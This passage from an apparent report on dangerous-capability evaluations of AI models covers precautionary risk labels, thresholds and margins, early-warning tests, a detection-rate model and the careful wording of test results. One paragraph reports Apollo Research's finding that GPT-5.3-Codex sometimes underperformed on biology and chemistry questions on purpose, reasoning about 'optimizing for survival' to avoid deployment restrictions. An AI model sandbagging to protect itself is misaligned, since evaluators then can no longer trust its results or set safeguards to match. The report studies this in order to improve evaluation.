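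Precautionary classifications can also lead to inflated claims, as happened with two OpenAI models without any new evidence. Fortune (2025) wrote that ChatGPT agent's High classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, but OpenAI had said only that it was treating the model as though this might be true. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'" in cyber security, although the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate attacks (Fortune, 2026).

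This mistake is easy to make because the label describes both what the developer believes about the model and which safeguards it has chosen. A developer that applied the label whenever p was just above 5% would expect about 19 in 20 of its labelled models to lack the capability. Such a policy could be sensible, but anyone who read the label as a finding would usually be wrong. After enough false alarms, people may stop paying attention to the label.

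When every new model gets the same label, readers also can't use it to tell the models apart. OpenAI has treated all its main GPT-5 models as High in biology, so readers can't tell from the label whether the latest one is just above the threshold or far above it. Publishing the developer's estimate of p next to the label would help.

Vague definitions make this worse. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compare the thresholds in developers' safety policies and find that many rely only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have little connection to evidence. Google's cyber threshold, for instance, requires "sufficient uplift" to cause additional harm on a severe scale, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a given model meets it. The start-up Magic's threshold is easier to check because it requires that the model cut an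 expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days at least tenfold.

Jackson and colleagues propose combining different kinds of evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables leading to it. For phishing, the variables might include how convincing a model's messages are and how often filters stop them. The network would give developers an explicit estimate to compare with the bar. That estimate would be only as reliable as the probabilities people put into the network, many of which would be guesses.

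### Margins and precursors

A developer that waits until a model reaches the dangerous level will be late, because testing takes time and the model keeps improving. It can set a lower alarm threshold. Suppose a developer is worried about models that can do 40-hour attacks, and it tests every three months. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, a model's time horizon grows about 1.56-fold between tests, so the threshold should be about 26 hours. This margin allows only for steady growth. AISI estimated that raising the token limit alone lengthened the best models' horizon sevenfold, so an evaluator who tested with a low limit would need a far larger margin.

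Scoring rules can also include a safety margin. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold in biology, it counts refusals as correct answers. On one test of laboratory know-how, GPT-5.2 refused or gave only a safe partial answer to 30% of the questions, so this rule could raise its score by up to 30 percentage points. The rule prevents refusals from hiding the model's knowledge, but the higher score isn't a fair estimate of that knowledge.

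Early-warning tests look for weaker skills that should appear before the dangerous one. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) calls the intolerable level a "red line" and places a "yellow line" below it. A model past the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, while development or deployment of a model past the red line should stop. None of the 18 models the lab tested crossed the yellow line in cyber offence. In biology and chemistry, the lab was "unable to rule out" that most of them had crossed it. That finding is a very weak claim about danger, because even a confirmed crossing of the yellow line would only be a warning.

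All such tests work only if the weaker skills come first. OpenAI based its canary thresholds on the assumption that a dangerous model would need the same three skills as past human attackers. That is plausible, but a model may use a method a person would not. One of OpenAI's range scenarios was built around a weakness published in 2025, which the designers expected a model to look up online. GPT-5.3-Codex found it without web access, by probing the target directly. A test of web research would have missed this method.

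A model's success rate on a whole task can also rise much more abruptly than its success rate on each step, because a small improvement at every step of a long attack greatly raises the chance of completing it. Evaluators who track only completed attacks will see a sudden jump that they might have anticipated by also tracking the steps.

A model might also hide early signs of a dangerous capability. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on biology and chemistry questions. In some cases it reasoned explicitly about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. If a model underperforms by as much as it needs to avoid restrictions, no safety margin is large enough to account for it.

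### How gaps in the tests delay detection

A set of tests may also have too few tests at the levels that matter. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this mathematically. They put danger on a single scale and assume that a model fails every test above its true level, y. At each level u below that, the tests have a sensitivity r(u), which measures how readily they detect that a model has reached it. The evaluators report the highest level they detect. If the threshold is y*, the chance that they miss a crossing is

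P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

A test can show that a model has crossed the threshold only if its difficulty lies between the threshold and the model's true level. Passing any number of easier tests is not enough, because a model below the threshold could pass them too.

Bova and colleagues compare a strong set of tests with a weak one on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. The table gives the chance that, when the model reaches level 10, evaluators still haven't noticed that it crossed the threshold.

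| Tests | Strong set | Weak set |
|---|---|---|
| Equally sensitive at every level | Below 0.01% | 8% |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | 41% |
| The same, with the threshold at 8 instead of 5 | 82% | 82% |

In the middle row, the strong set still does fairly well because it is good at detecting models between levels 5 and 6, just past the threshold. In the last row, the threshold lies where both sets are weak, so the strong set's better tests at lower levels make no difference.

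In the model, the delay in noticing a crossing can also look shorter than it is. With the weak set, evaluators who notice the crossing do so 1.5 levels late on average if sensitivity is constant, but 1.27 levels late if sensitivity falls above level 6. The average is lower because evaluators never notice many of the crossings they would otherwise have noticed late, so these aren't counted.

Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the testing effort between tests near the level of the current best models and tests for much greater danger. Evaluators who tested only far above the threshold would not know how close a model was to it until the model was well past it.

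Their formula is probably too optimistic, because it treats each test as an independent chance to detect a dangerous capability. A poor scaffold or deliberate underperformance can cause every test to miss it. The formula also leaves out false alarms, so it can't be used to work out when extra tests would do more harm than good. And real dangers don't fit on one scale, since a model may be excellent at exploits and poor at avoiding detection.

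Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench could not show the limit of Astra's skill, because the benchmark had no harder tasks.

### Wording the claim

The usual phrases for a dangerous capability differ greatly in strength. The table puts the strongest first.

| Phrase | What it claims | What should support it |
|---|---|---|
| "The model can take over company networks" | It succeeds against such networks in general | Verified successes on a varied sample of networks, with success rates |
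| "The model is at least capable of taking over networks like this one" | It can do this much, and perhaps more | A verified success, its conditions, and a reason to think that similar networks would fall too |
| "The developer cannot rule out that the model can take over networks" | The probability is above the developer's bar for acting | An estimate of the probability, and the bar |
| "There is no evidence that the model can take over networks" | Nobody has seen it happen | An account of how hard anyone looked |

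"No evidence" is the weakest of these phrases because it can be true both of a model that failed a thousand well-designed runs and of one that nobody has tested. An evaluator who has run tests should instead give the number of failures and the upper bound. "The model cannot take over networks" is as strong a claim as saying that it can, not a weaker version of any of these phrases.

More than one of these phrases can also apply to the same model. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had High capability, and also that it could not rule this out. Both statements were true, but a reader who saw only one could be reassured or alarmed, depending on which.

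A report of test results should state:

- the exact version of the model, and whether its safeguards were on
- the task, the scaffold, the tools, the token budget and any human help
- the number of runs and successes, how many runs the evaluators left out, and why
- how they checked the successes, including any that came by an unintended route
- a confidence interval, and whether it covers only repeated runs or also differences between tasks (OpenAI warns that its intervals for ChatGPT agent reflect the first far better than the second)
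- what the test left out that a real attacker would face
- what the developer decided, separately from what the evaluators found.

As an invented example, suppose that a model succeeds in 2 of 40 runs on one range. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.6% to 17%. A fair claim would be:

> The March version of Model X, with its cyber safeguards switched off, took over one simulated company network in 2 of 40 runs. The network had no active defenders. The model started inside it, with a basic scaffold, a limit of 100 million tokens per run and no human help. The evaluators confirmed both successes from the logs and excluded no runs. The model is at least capable of taking over this network under these conditions. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 0.6% to 17% and applies only to this network and set-up. The evaluators have not tested higher token limits or other networks.

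The developer's decision belongs in a separate statement, for example: "The developer estimates a 20% chance that Model X meets the definition of High. Its bar for acting is 5%, so it is applying the High safeguards as a precaution."

The width of the interval matters to anyone planning a defence, because an attacker might need anywhere from about six runs per success to about 160. At $85 a run, a success would cost an average of about $500 to $14,000.

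A newspaper with room for one sentence could write that the model took over an undefended simulated network in 2 of 40 attempts. "It can hack companies" leaves out the conditions, and "it fails 95% of the time" suggests that an attacker gets only one try.
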